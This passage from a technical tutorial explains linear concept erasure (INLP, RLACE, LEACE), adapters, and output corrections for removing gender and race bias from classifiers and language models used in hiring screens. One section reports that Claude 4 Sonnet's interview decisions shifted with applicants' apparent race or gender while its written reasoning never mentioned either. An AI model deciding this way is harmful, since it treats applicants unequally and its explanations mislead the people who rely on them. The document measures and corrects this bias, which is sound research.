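| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. RLACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to that level by removing one direction. INLP had to remove a third of the representation to do the same and lost seven points of accuracy on occupation, though it narrowed the gap slightly more. The same experiment included BERT models that had undergone conventional adversarial training, in which the whole network learns to defeat a gender classifier. By the end of training, these classifiers could no longer predict gender, but a newly trained probe still did so with 99% accuracy.

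### LEACE

RLACE showed that erasing one direction is enough, but it needs gradient training and gives only an approximate solution. Mean projection is exact and fast, but it moves the data further than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is also exact and fast, and it minimises the mean squared distance between r(x) and x among all affine maps with Pa = 0.

The derivation has three steps. The first is to whiten the data, that is, to replace x with

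u = S^(−1/2)(x − μ)

The whitened data has variance 1 in every direction, and its components in perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The covariance of u with z is q = S^(−1/2)a.

Next, split u into its component along q and everything perpendicular to q. The perpendicular part has no covariance with z and can stay. The component along q has to go, and no linear function of the perpendicular part can help to rebuild it, because the two are uncorrelated. The smallest sufficient change is therefore to delete that component and nothing else:

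u* = u − q(q·u)/(q·q)

Finally, undo the whitening by multiplying by S^(1/2) and adding μ. Since S^(1/2)q = a and q·q = a′S⁻¹a, the result is

r(x) = x − a · a′S⁻¹(x − μ) / (a′S⁻¹a)

or, in the form r(x) = Px + c,

P = I − a a′S⁻¹ / (a′S⁻¹a) and c = μ − Pμ

Multiplying P by a gives a − a = 0, as guardedness requires. The map is also optimal in the original coordinates. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of uncorrelated whitened components, and the best approximation that omits one component leaves the other weights unchanged. This holds for every coordinate separately, so LEACE is optimal under any weighting of the coordinates.

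The methods differ in the directions they use to estimate the attribute and to shift x. The vector S⁻¹a in the formula is, up to scale, the weight vector of the best least-squares probe for z. LEACE uses this probe to estimate the attribute from x, then shifts x along a in proportion to the estimate. INLP with a least-squares probe uses S⁻¹a for both steps, so some covariance remains. Mean projection uses a for both steps, which removes the covariance but gives a worse estimate of the attribute, so it moves the data more than necessary.

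On the biographies, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on occupation from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, without refitting the head. It ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE. The papers on INLP, RLACE and LEACE start from gaps of 0.184, 0.145 and 0.198 for BERT on this dataset, so gaps can only be meaningfully compared within a paper. LEACE is still a standard component of other methods. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses it to measure how much removing one concept damages another.

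If the owner knows the attribute of every new example, an even smaller change is possible. Belrose and colleagues show that the optimal edit is then to predict x from z by regression and subtract the prediction. Kim and colleagues removed patient attributes this way in their audit of chest X-rays. In a hiring screen, this would mean using each applicant's sex when making the decision.

### Why an oblique projection moves the data less

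LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning that it moves points onto a plane in a direction that isn't perpendicular to the plane. A perpendicular move would be the shortest way to reach a given plane, but guardedness requires the points to move along a, leaving only the choice of plane open. Mean projection always uses the plane perpendicular to a, whereas LEACE tilts the plane to run along the cloud of data, so that most points start close to it.

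The mean squared distances are

orthogonal: a′Sa / (a′a)
LEACE: a′a / (a′S⁻¹a)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, LEACE's distance is never the larger of the two. The distances are equal only if a is an eigenvector of S, which is always true when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for standardised data of this kind, LEACE reduces to simply removing a direction.

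In the example with f1 and f2 = f1 + z, the covariance a is (0, 1). Mean projection replaces f2 with 0, and the mean squared distance is 2. LEACE gives

P = [1 0; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. It replaces f2 with f1, so each point moves only by z and the mean squared distance is 1. Since f1 is independent of z, the attribute is gone in both cases. But f2 was partly a copy of f1, and LEACE has preserved that part.

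This matters when the existing head relies on f2. After mean projection, such a head would receive a constant, but after LEACE it still receives f1. LEACE's advantage can disappear if the owner refits the head. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that refitting the head without regularisation gives the same predictions for all projections that remove the same directions.

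An orthogonal projection can severely degrade a large network's predictions if nobody retrains the layers after it. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method that removes the same directions. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. The projection angle may not account for all of the difference between LEACE and SAL, because this version of SAL also ignores the mean of the data.

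### The procedure

The inputs are n representations of d numbers each, with their labels and attribute values. For a binary attribute, the steps are as follows.

1. Run the frozen encoder on the fitting examples and save the exact vectors that enter the head. Use examples that the encoder did not train on, since a network can separate its own training examples unusually well, and keep the audit's test set out of the fitting.
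2. Give each example a weight so that the four combinations of label and attribute count equally. Discarding examples until the groups are the same size also works, but if one group is much smaller than the rest, weighting can cut the error variance of the estimated a by up to three quarters.
3. Compute the weighted mean μ, the weighted covariance matrix S, and the weighted covariance a between x and z. Coding z as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1 makes no difference, because the formula for P is unaffected by the scale of a.
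4. If n is not many times larger than d, regularise S.
5. Solve the linear system S·v = a for v, and compute s = v·a.
6. For every new representation, compute t = v·(x − μ)/s and pass x − t·a to the head.
7. Check that the two weighted group means now agree on the fitting data. In an experiment on face recognition, *TEMPER* (2026) reports agreement to 13 decimal places, so a visible difference points to a mistake in the code.

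Subtracting μ in step 6 leaves the weighted average representation unchanged. Without the subtraction, the layer would also shift every representation by the same amount along a, which would move all the head's scores relative to its threshold.

Most of the computation goes into the covariance matrix, which takes about n·d² multiplications for n vectors of length d. For 10,000 vectors of length 768, the size the standard BERT model produces, that is about six billion multiplications, which take seconds on a laptop. The statistics can be accumulated batch by batch, without storing all the vectors. Once fitted, the layer needs about 2d multiplications per example, a negligible amount next to the encoder's computation.

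EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, provides a Python package called *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*. Its LeaceFitter class collects the statistics. The debiasing toolkit DetoxAI can apply LEACE to chosen layers of a trained network and uses 15,000 examples by default.

### When examples are few

LEACE equalises the means on the data used to fit it, but He and colleagues point out that they may still differ on new data. The layer removes the estimated direction, which differs slightly from the true one.

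A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the noise within each group has variance 1 in all d directions and that the group means are 2 apart, so the best linear probe is 84.1% accurate. With n/2 examples in each group, every coordinate of the estimated difference between the means has an error variance of 4/n, and over d coordinates the errors add up to 4d/n. The squared distance between the true means that survives the erasure is then about

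4 · (4d/n) / (4 + 4d/n)

For a representation of 1,000 numbers this gives:

| Fitting examples | Distance left between the means | Best linear probe on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 54% |

With DetoxAI's default of 15,000 examples, the figure would be 60%. A probe trained on the fitting data would find nothing in any of these cases. The figures assume a probe with unlimited data of its own, so a real probe would find less. More fitting examples reduce the leak, and so does a shorter representation. Compressing to 300 numbers first would lower the 62% to 57%, but it may discard directions that the head uses.

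Regularising S solves a different problem. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, and if there are only slightly more, the inverse greatly exaggerates directions in which the sample happens to vary little. The probe v then gives erratic estimates on new data, and the layer shifts the representations erratically too. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces S with

(1 − λ)·S + λ·m·I

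where m is the average variance of the features and λ lies between 0 and 1. This does not weaken the erasure on the fitting data, since Pa = 0 whichever invertible covariance matrix goes into the formula. With λ = 0 the layer is LEACE, and with λ = 1 it is mean projection, so the owner can choose λ by how far the layer moves held-out data. Jin and colleagues note that shrinkage towards the identity matrix makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, which is a reason to put all features on the same scale first.

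An oblique projection can also make vectors longer, unlike an orthogonal one. In the example with f1 and f2, LEACE turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of a language model, the vectors in some models grew until the computation broke down. To prevent this, they compare the total variance before and after the erasure. If it has risen, they mix P with the orthogonal projection until the two totals match, and the mixture still satisfies Pa = 0. On the fitting data, the exact LEACE formula can only lower the total variance, so a rise indicates rounding errors or a badly estimated S.

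### Attributes with more than two values

For an attribute with k values, such as race in a hospital's records, z becomes a list of k indicators, each 1 if the example has that value and 0 otherwise. The covariance of x with these indicators is a matrix A with k columns, and the layer is

P = I − A(A′S⁻¹A)⁺A′S⁻¹

The raised plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because the indicators always add up to 1, so one of them is redundant. Guardedness again means that all the group means are equal. Making them equal requires deleting at most k − 1 directions. To remove 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 directions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

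Someone who wants to erase both sex and race should fit a layer for sex, then fit a layer for race on its output. If both layers are fitted on the original data and then chained, the layer for race removes the wrong direction, because the layer for sex has changed how the representation covaries with race. Neither approach equalises the means of intersections such as Black women and White men. Equalising those means requires treating every combination of sex and race as a separate value of one attribute, with enough examples of each.

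LEACE also works for a continuous attribute such as age, but its guarantee then covers only probes that minimise squared error. A representation that differs between the middle-aged and everyone else may have no covariance with age, in which case the layer would leave it unchanged. Dividing age into bands solves this, but the layer then removes one more direction for each additional band.

Removing all covariance between the representation and the attribute eliminates just as many directions when the relationship is weak as when it is strong. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) works out an extreme case, in which the attribute is a vector with as many independent directions as the representation. The only map that removes all the covariance then sends every input to zero, even though some of the covariances are small.

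### The two-feature example with a fitted layer

In the two-feature example, where x1 is the label plus noise and x2 is the attribute z plus noise, the head trained on skewed data computes x1 + 0.588·x2. Now fit the layer on a sample in which all four groups are equally large. Label and attribute are independent in this sample, so x1 has no covariance with z and a = (0, 1). Each feature still has variance 2, and the two are now uncorrelated, so S is twice the identity matrix. The formula gives

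P = [1 0; 0 0]

and since the mean is zero, r(x) = (x1, 0). The layer removes x2 and leaves x1 untouched. Mean projection would give the same result here, because the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

The existing head now computes x1 alone, so it is equally accurate in every group:

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned groups | 91.4% | 84.1% |
| Conflicting groups | 63.9% | 84.1% |
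| Average, with 90% aligned | 88.7% | 84.1% |

In the balanced sample, no linear probe can now predict z. In the original population, a probe on x1 still predicts z correctly 77.3% of the time, but only because x1 predicts the label and the label is correlated with the attribute. A layer fitted on the skewed data would have a = (0.8, 1) and would also remove part of the evidence in x1. Even a layer that blocks every linear probe may leave information that a nonlinear probe can use, such as the differences in spread between groups that *MANCE* (2026) describes, but in this example the layer removes x2 entirely.

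## Attaching the layer to the deployed model

An erasure layer usually goes between the encoder and the head, where it edits the same vectors the owner fitted it on. The layer gives both attribute groups the same mean representation on the fitting data, so a linear head also gives them the same mean score. The share of each group that scores above the decision threshold can still differ.

Belrose and colleagues point out an exception for heads with several labels. Such a head usually turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which is nonlinear, so another classifier that takes these probabilities as input can recover some of the attribute. A hospital that feeds one model's probabilities into a second model should therefore test the second model too.

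### Erasing at an earlier layer

Some classifiers have no single linear head. The head may consist of several layers, or the classifier may be a language model that answers in words. In these cases, the owner can erase the attribute at an earlier layer, but later nonlinear layers may reconstruct it.

Suppose that one layer of a network outputs three numbers. Two of them, b1 and b2, are independent and each +1 or −1 equally often. The third is their product, which equals the attribute z. LEACE deletes the third number and leaves b1 and b2 alone, because neither has any covariance with z. No linear probe can now predict z. But

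z = |b1 + b2| − 1

and a network can compute an absolute value with two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One unit takes b1 + b2 and the other takes −(b1 + b2). A single further layer can thus restore the attribute perfectly, in a form that a linear head can use.

Whether a frozen network contains such units depends on its training, so an owner who erases early should run a new probe on the vectors that reach the head. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most language models, can also restore the attribute through their attention layers, which copy information between tokens (words or parts of words). Each token has its own vector, so if the owner edits only one, a later layer can copy the attribute back from the others.

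Probes are also a poor guide to which layer to edit. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted missing words. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. Holstege and colleagues found something similar for gender in a BERT model that they had trained to recognise professors' biographies. The covariance between representation and gender had a length of 0.30 to 0.44 in layers 7 to 10 and more than 1 in layers 11 and 12. (The comparison is rough, because these lengths also depend on the scale of each layer's output.)

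### Erasing at every layer

An owner can try to stop later layers from rebuilding the attribute by erasing it at each of them. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. Fitting all the erasure layers on the original network and switching them on together may fail, because each edit changes the inputs of every later layer. They therefore fit them in order:

1. Fit LEACE on the vectors that enter the network's first layer.
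2. Apply it, and run the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit the next erasure layer on the vectors that come out, and continue to the end of the network.

Storing the intermediate vectors took up to 500 gigabytes in the reported experiments. Recomputing them avoids the storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

The procedure can badly damage a network that depends on the information removed. After Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from four language models in the Pythia family, three predicted text worse than a model based only on token frequencies. A language model can hardly write grammatical text without this information, but a model that reads résumés should depend much less on an applicant's sex. Belrose and colleagues wanted to see tests on such narrower concepts.

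### Race and gender in models that screen applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran such a test with a simpler edit than LEACE. They gave language models 111 real résumés and asked whether to interview the applicants for IT jobs. Each résumé appeared under names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant, and they measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups for the same résumés.

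Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With an otherwise bare prompt, the four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. Adding realistic details about the employer, such as job locations and text from Meta's public careers page, led to gaps of up to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same details. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller.

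Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models at every layer:

1. Run the model on short artificial decision scenarios that differ in the person's race or gender, and average the vectors of all tokens separately for the two groups.
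2. Take the difference between the two averages, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Find the midpoint m between the two groups' averages along u.
4. In use, replace every token's vector v with v − (u·v − m)u, and do this for race and gender at once.

The edit moves each vector to the midpoint along u. Moving it to zero instead left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Unlike LEACE, the edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the difference between the group means, so some of that difference can remain even on the fitting data. For a hiring screen, this matters less than the model's decisions, which Karvonen and Marks used to judge the edit.

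The gaps fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. Although the scenarios in step 1 had used names, the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network (Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, against Georgetown or Emory). This is good evidence that the directions were not specific to one kind of prompt. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that only halved the racial bias and generalized poorly across prompt templates.

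The side effects varied by model. MMLU, in the table below, is a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate, bare prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

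Correcting bias cannot fully explain the change in the last column for Gemma-3 12B, though Karvonen and Marks give it as the main reason for the changes in that column. Moving one group's interview rate to match the other's changes the average by half the gap, so closing a gap of 11 points would change the average by 5.5 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit evidently raised this model's interview rates for both groups, and an employer would have to adjust the selection standard afterwards.

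The study covered two races, two genders and one occupation, and its prompts had no detailed job descriptions. Bias can differ in other settings. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés written for Singapore and found that they favoured hobbies, languages and other details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used a similar task with 111 résumés and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although the internal signals that influence hiring did differ. An employer therefore has to measure the bias with its own prompts and applicants before fitting anything.

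*PopResume* (2026) argues that inserting a name into a résumé breaks the natural links between the attribute and the rest of the text, so a name-swapping test cannot trace how a disparity arises through, say, work history. A model that passes the test may still treat real applicants unequally.

This kind of editing requires the model's weights. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that prompts are one of the few remedies left to people who use a closed model through its provider. Prompting is a weak remedy, though. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried two prompt-based methods in a hiring task, and neither worked.

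### Keeping or refitting the head

With the layer in place, the owner can keep the existing head or refit it on the edited representations. This choice determines how much the type of projection matters. Holstege and colleagues proved that projections that remove the same directions are interchangeable once the head is refit without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

To see why, let P and Q be two such projections. If P maps two representations to the same point, their difference is something P removes. Q removes it too, so Q also maps them to a single point. The same holds with P and Q exchanged, so an invertible linear map F turns every Px into Qx. For any head on the outputs of P, the owner can combine its weights with the inverse of F to get a head on the outputs of Q with identical scores. Both projections therefore allow the same set of predictions, and minimizing a loss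 that depends only on the scores and has a unique minimum gives the same predictions with either one.

The earlier example with f1 and f2 = f1 + z shows why this result does not hold with a penalty. Mean projection turns the representation into (f1, 0), and LEACE turns it into (f1, f1). To produce the score f1, a head needs the weights (1, 0) after mean projection but only (0.5, 0.5) after LEACE. The sum of squared weights is therefore 1 after mean projection and 0.5 after LEACE, so the penalty shrinks the score less after LEACE. If the target is f1 and the head minimises squared error plus the sum of squared weights, the refitted score is 0.5·f1 after mean projection and 0.67·f1 after LEACE.

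A penalty is sometimes unavoidable. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear head can usually separate the training labels perfectly, and the logistic loss then has no minimum because larger weights always reduce it further. The theorem does not apply in that case, but its effect is visible when there is enough data. When Holstege and colleagues lowered the penalty on a BERT classifier towards zero, the differences between projections disappeared.

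They also compared kept and refitted heads on the full set of 28 occupations in Bias in Bios. The gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, in percentage points:

| Projection | Accuracy, head kept | Gap, head kept | Accuracy, head refitted | Gap, head refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| Mean projection | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
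| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |

With the old head, mean projection lowered accuracy by about three points, while LEACE barely changed it. Refitting the head removed this difference, even though the new heads were fitted with a penalty.

Refitting can also undo part of the correction. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, refitting after LEACE raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap from 0.084 to 0.158. The gap had been 0.198 before the erasure, so refitting reversed about two thirds of the improvement, probably because the new head learned from the same skewed biographies. LEACE equalises the overall means for men and women, but differences within an occupation can remain, and a new head can learn to use them.

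An owner who keeps the existing head should use LEACE or another projection that changes the representations little. Keeping the head is the only option without labelled data to train a new one. An owner who refits the head can use whichever projection is easiest to compute, and should focus instead on weighting every group equally in the training data so that the new head does not relearn the shortcut. Refitting takes little time, so both approaches are worth testing on held-out examples.

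### Folding the layer into the head

If the head is linear, the layer need not exist as a separate step. Let the head compute w·x + k, with weights w and a constant k. After the layer r(x) = Px + c, the score is

w·(Px + c) + k = (P′w)·x + (w·c + k)

where P′ is the transpose of P. This is again a linear head, with weights P′w and constant w·c + k. The owner can compute both once and store them in place of the old values. The classifier then has the same size and speed as before. A head with several labels works the same way, with one set of weights per label.

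For LEACE, with v = S⁻¹a and s = v·a as in the fitting procedure, the new weights are

w − ((w·a)/s)·v

The number w·a is the covariance between the head's score and the attribute. If it is zero, the layer leaves the decisions unchanged. Otherwise, LEACE subtracts just enough of the attribute probe v from the head's weights to make the covariance zero. In the two-feature example, the head has weights (1, 0.588), a is (0, 1) and v is (0, 0.5). The subtraction gives the correct weights, (1, 0).

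Folding the layer into the classifier head changes only the model's decisions. The encoder still outputs the original representation, so anyone who receives it can recover the attribute as easily as before. An owner who shares representations needs to keep the layer as a separate step and share only its output. A separate step is also easier to switch off and document.

### Adapters that can be switched off

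An affine layer applies the same edit to every input, removes only linear information, and requires access to the representation. Model owners who cannot accept these limits have to train something larger than an affine layer.

Sometimes a system needs the attribute for some inputs and should ignore it for others. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, give the example of a search engine. Gender should not affect the results for "how to become CEO?", but it is relevant to a search about early symptoms of pregnancy. Their method, DAM, puts the correction into adapters, which are small networks inserted into a frozen transformer. Training has three stages:

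1. Train one adapter for the task itself, such as predicting occupations.
2. Train a separate adapter for each protected attribute. A small classifier tries to predict the attribute from the adapter's output. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the error signal that passes from this classifier back to the adapter. The classifier thus learns to predict the attribute, while the adapter learns to make the prediction fail.
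3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer that mixes their outputs, with both the task and the removal of the attributes as objectives.

The owner can restore the original behaviour by using only the task adapter's output. The method needs training examples with both labels and attributes, and access to the network's internals. It also has many more parameters than an erasure layer. Kumar and colleagues trained about 25 million parameters with BERT-Base, whereas a LEACE layer for one binary attribute consists of a few vectors.

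They compared the task adapter alone with the full method, using a nonlinear probe that they trained afterwards. The probe's score is its average accuracy over the attribute's values:

| Task and attribute | Accuracy on task | Probe's score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, gender | 84.8% → 84.9% | 67.8% → 58.9% | 50% |
| Hate speech, race | 82.3% → 84.8% | 95.9% → 73.5% | 50% |
| User mentions in tweets, gender | 92.3% → 92.4% | 70.0% → 51.6% | 50% |
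| User mentions in tweets, age | 92.3% → 92.4% | 42.9% → 22.0% | 20% |

The adapters did not reduce accuracy, but race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect of the tweets, remained particularly easy to detect. INLP, the iterative projection method, hid gender in the biographies better, with a probe score of 50.5%, but its accuracy on occupation was only 66.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues had kept 75.2% accuracy with INLP on BERT, so this comparison may understate how well projection methods preserve accuracy. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an attribute does not by itself ensure that the classifier works equally well for every group.

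### Corrections triggered by a detector

Correcting every input can reduce accuracy for people whom the classifier already handled well. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) therefore corrects only the inputs that seem to need it. A small detector takes an intermediate representation and estimates the probability that the example belongs to the minority group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the network adds a correction to the weights of a chosen layer. The correction uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents it as the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters.

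Zhou and colleagues train the correction on sets of three examples: one from the minority group, one from the majority with the same label, and one with a different label. The loss is low when the minority example is closer to the majority example than to the one with a different label, by at least a fixed margin. This pulls the two groups together within each label, which LEACE is not designed to do.

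They also derive when the correction leaves average accuracy intact. Let p be the minority's share of the data, G the accuracy that the correction would gain for the minority and L the accuracy that it would cost the majority. If the detector flags a share T of the minority and a share E of the majority, average accuracy does not fall as long as

T/E ≥ ((1 − p)/p) · (L/G)

For example, suppose the minority is 5% of the data, with a gain of 10 points and a loss of 1 point. The right-hand side is 19 · 0.1 = 1.9, so a detector that flags 80% of the minority can wrongly flag up to 42% of the majority. The formula assumes that the correction works as well on flagged examples as on the rest of their group. This may not hold, because the detector may miss the unusual cases that need the correction most.

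Zhou and colleagues tested FairNet with attribute labels for only part of the training data. On CelebA, the classifier predicted sex, with blond hair as the spurious attribute. This reverses the usual task, so the figures are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.5%, and average accuracy went from 95.8% to 95.9%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.5% and average accuracy did not change. Correcting every CelebA image, instead of only those the detector flagged, lowered average accuracy to 94.1% and hardly changed worst-group accuracy.

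Their best figures, 88.2% and 78.5% in the worst group, come from a version that replaces the detector with the true attribute of each test example. In hiring, using the true attribute would carry the same legal risk as setting a separate threshold for each group. The version with a detector may carry that risk too, because it infers group membership and then processes people differently.

### Corrections to the output alone

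An owner who buys predictions from a vendor may see neither weights nor representations. The Inference-Time Rule Eraser of Zhang and colleagues needs only the probabilities that the classifier gives to each label. In their analysis with Bayes' rule, the shortcut enters the odds through the frequency of each label among training examples with the same attribute. Dividing by that frequency would remove it, but the owner does not know the frequency and has to estimate it from the classifier's behaviour:

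1. Collect a calibration set with labels and attributes, and record the classifier's probabilities for each example.
2. For each example, average the logarithms of these probabilities with those for examples that have the same attribute but other labels. The evidence for the different labels roughly cancels, leaving the classifier's preference for some labels given the attribute.
3. Train a second network, the patch model, to predict this preference from the input alone.
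4. For each new input, subtract the logarithm of the patch model's output from the logarithm of the classifier's output, and rescale the results into probabilities.

Suppose a bird classifier gives a 60% probability of a waterbird for a picture with a water background, and the patch model gives 90% for the same picture. Dividing the classifier's odds of 1.5 by the patch model's odds of 9 gives odds of 0.17, so the corrected probability of a waterbird is 14%. The cancellation in step 2 works only if the evidence is about equally strong for each label. If waterbirds are generally easier to recognise than landbirds, the patch model will treat part of that difference as bias.

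Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven image and tabular datasets and report that it outperformed even methods that retrain the network with fairness constraints. The method needs more than the classifier's outputs. For calibration, they used a sixth of each training set, which for CelebA would be about 27,000 images with both labels and attributes. Their patch model, an 18-layer network alongside a 34-layer classifier, has to run on every input. This method, too, cannot be used if a vendor returns only a final decision, without probabilities.

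Other corrections applied outside the network have different requirements. The method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* changes thresholds or output labels by group until the error rates match, so it needs each person's attribute at decision time. Zhang and colleagues also describe two methods that leave the classifier unchanged and alter the input image, one by changing its pixels slightly and the other by adding a border. Training either requires gradients from inside the classifier, which a vendor is unlikely to provide.

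An owner who has the representation can usually do better by editing it than by correcting the score with a patch model. In the two-feature example, the head computes x1 + 0.588·x2, where x2 is the attribute z plus noise. An ideal patch model would output the attribute's average effect on the score, 0.588·z. Subtracting this leaves x1 + 0.588·(x2 − z), where x2 − z is noise. All four groups then have an accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 84.1% for the erasure layer, which removes x2 before its noise can enter the score.

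## When the attribute is correlated with the label

The layer in the two-feature example worked because the sample used to fit it had four groups of equal size. Most samples have the same skew as the training data, and fitting a layer on such a sample can make the classifier worse.

In the example, x1 is the label plus noise, x2 is the attribute plus noise, and label and attribute agree in 90% of cases. In this skewed population the attribute's covariance with x2 is 1. Its covariance with x1 is 0.8, because x1 follows the label and the label goes with the attribute. So a = (0.8, 1), and LEACE's formula gives

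P = [0.68, −0.544; −0.4, 0.32]

Both rows are multiples of x1 − 0.8·x2, so only that quantity remains. The existing head multiplies it by a positive number, as would a refitted head, so the two give identical decisions.

In an aligned case with y = z = +1, x1 − 0.8·x2 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²) = 1.281, so its sign is correct 56.2% of the time. In a conflicting case, the mean is 1.8.

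| | Without a layer | Fitted on balanced data | Fitted on skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned groups | 91.4% | 84.1% | 56.2% |
| Conflicting groups | 63.9% | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| Average, with 90% aligned | 88.7% | 84.1% | 59.8% |

The worst group is now one where the attribute and label agree instead of disagree, because the head now treats the attribute as evidence against the label. The layer's output, x1 − 0.8·x2, still has the same mean for both attribute values, as LEACE guarantees. Equalizing the means required a negative weight on x2 large enough to cancel everything that the label reveals about the attribute.

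He and colleagues split the covariance a into two parts, which shows where the damage comes from. One part is the average covariance of representation and attribute within each class. The other passes through the label, and it points along the difference between the class means. Here the split is

(0.8, 1) = (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64)

The first part is the attribute's own contribution and lies entirely in x2. The second is the label's signal, scaled by the correlation between the label and the attribute. LEACE removes the sum, so the stronger the correlation, the closer the deleted direction is to the one needed to predict the label.

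### Probes that learn the task

Methods such as INLP, which remove the directions a trained probe uses to predict the attribute, have the same problem, because the probe will also use task features if they raise its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe can use task features even when the attribute's own features already predict the attribute perfectly.

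Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.) Suppose that an attribute feature has the sign of the attribute and a magnitude of 1 in aligned examples and 3 in conflicting ones. A task feature has the sign of the label and always has a magnitude of 1. A probe can predict the attribute without errors from the attribute feature alone, with a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally also gives no errors, but increases the margin to 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. The margin grows because adding the task feature moves the aligned examples, which were nearest to the boundary, further away. It moves the conflicting examples closer, but they started at a distance of 3 and remain outside the original margin.

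In the two-feature example, INLP then projects out a direction that mixes both features. The least-squares probe for the attribute has weights proportional to (0.588, 1), and removing that direction leaves x1 − 0.588·x2. Accuracy becomes 63.9% in the aligned groups and 91.4% in the conflicting ones, the reverse of the original figures. A head that had used only x1, and was fair to begin with, would end up with the same accuracies. The remaining feature still covaries with the attribute, so a second round of INLP removes it too and leaves nothing.

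Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested this on text classifiers that they had trained not to rely on the attribute. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on examples that all had the same attribute value, so the attribute could not help it predict the label, and then ran INLP with the head frozen. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On MultiNLI, with contradiction as the label and negation words such as "nobody" as the attribute, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every correlation above zero that they tried. On two collections of tweets, with gender and race as the attributes, accuracy ended below 60%. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

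Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to spot sentences containing number words, and the attribute was sentence length, which agreed with the label in 80% of cases. By the time accuracy started to fall, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the first round of INLP. All these classifiers lost accuracy when INLP removed an attribute they had never used, so an auditor should not take such a loss as evidence that a classifier used the attribute.

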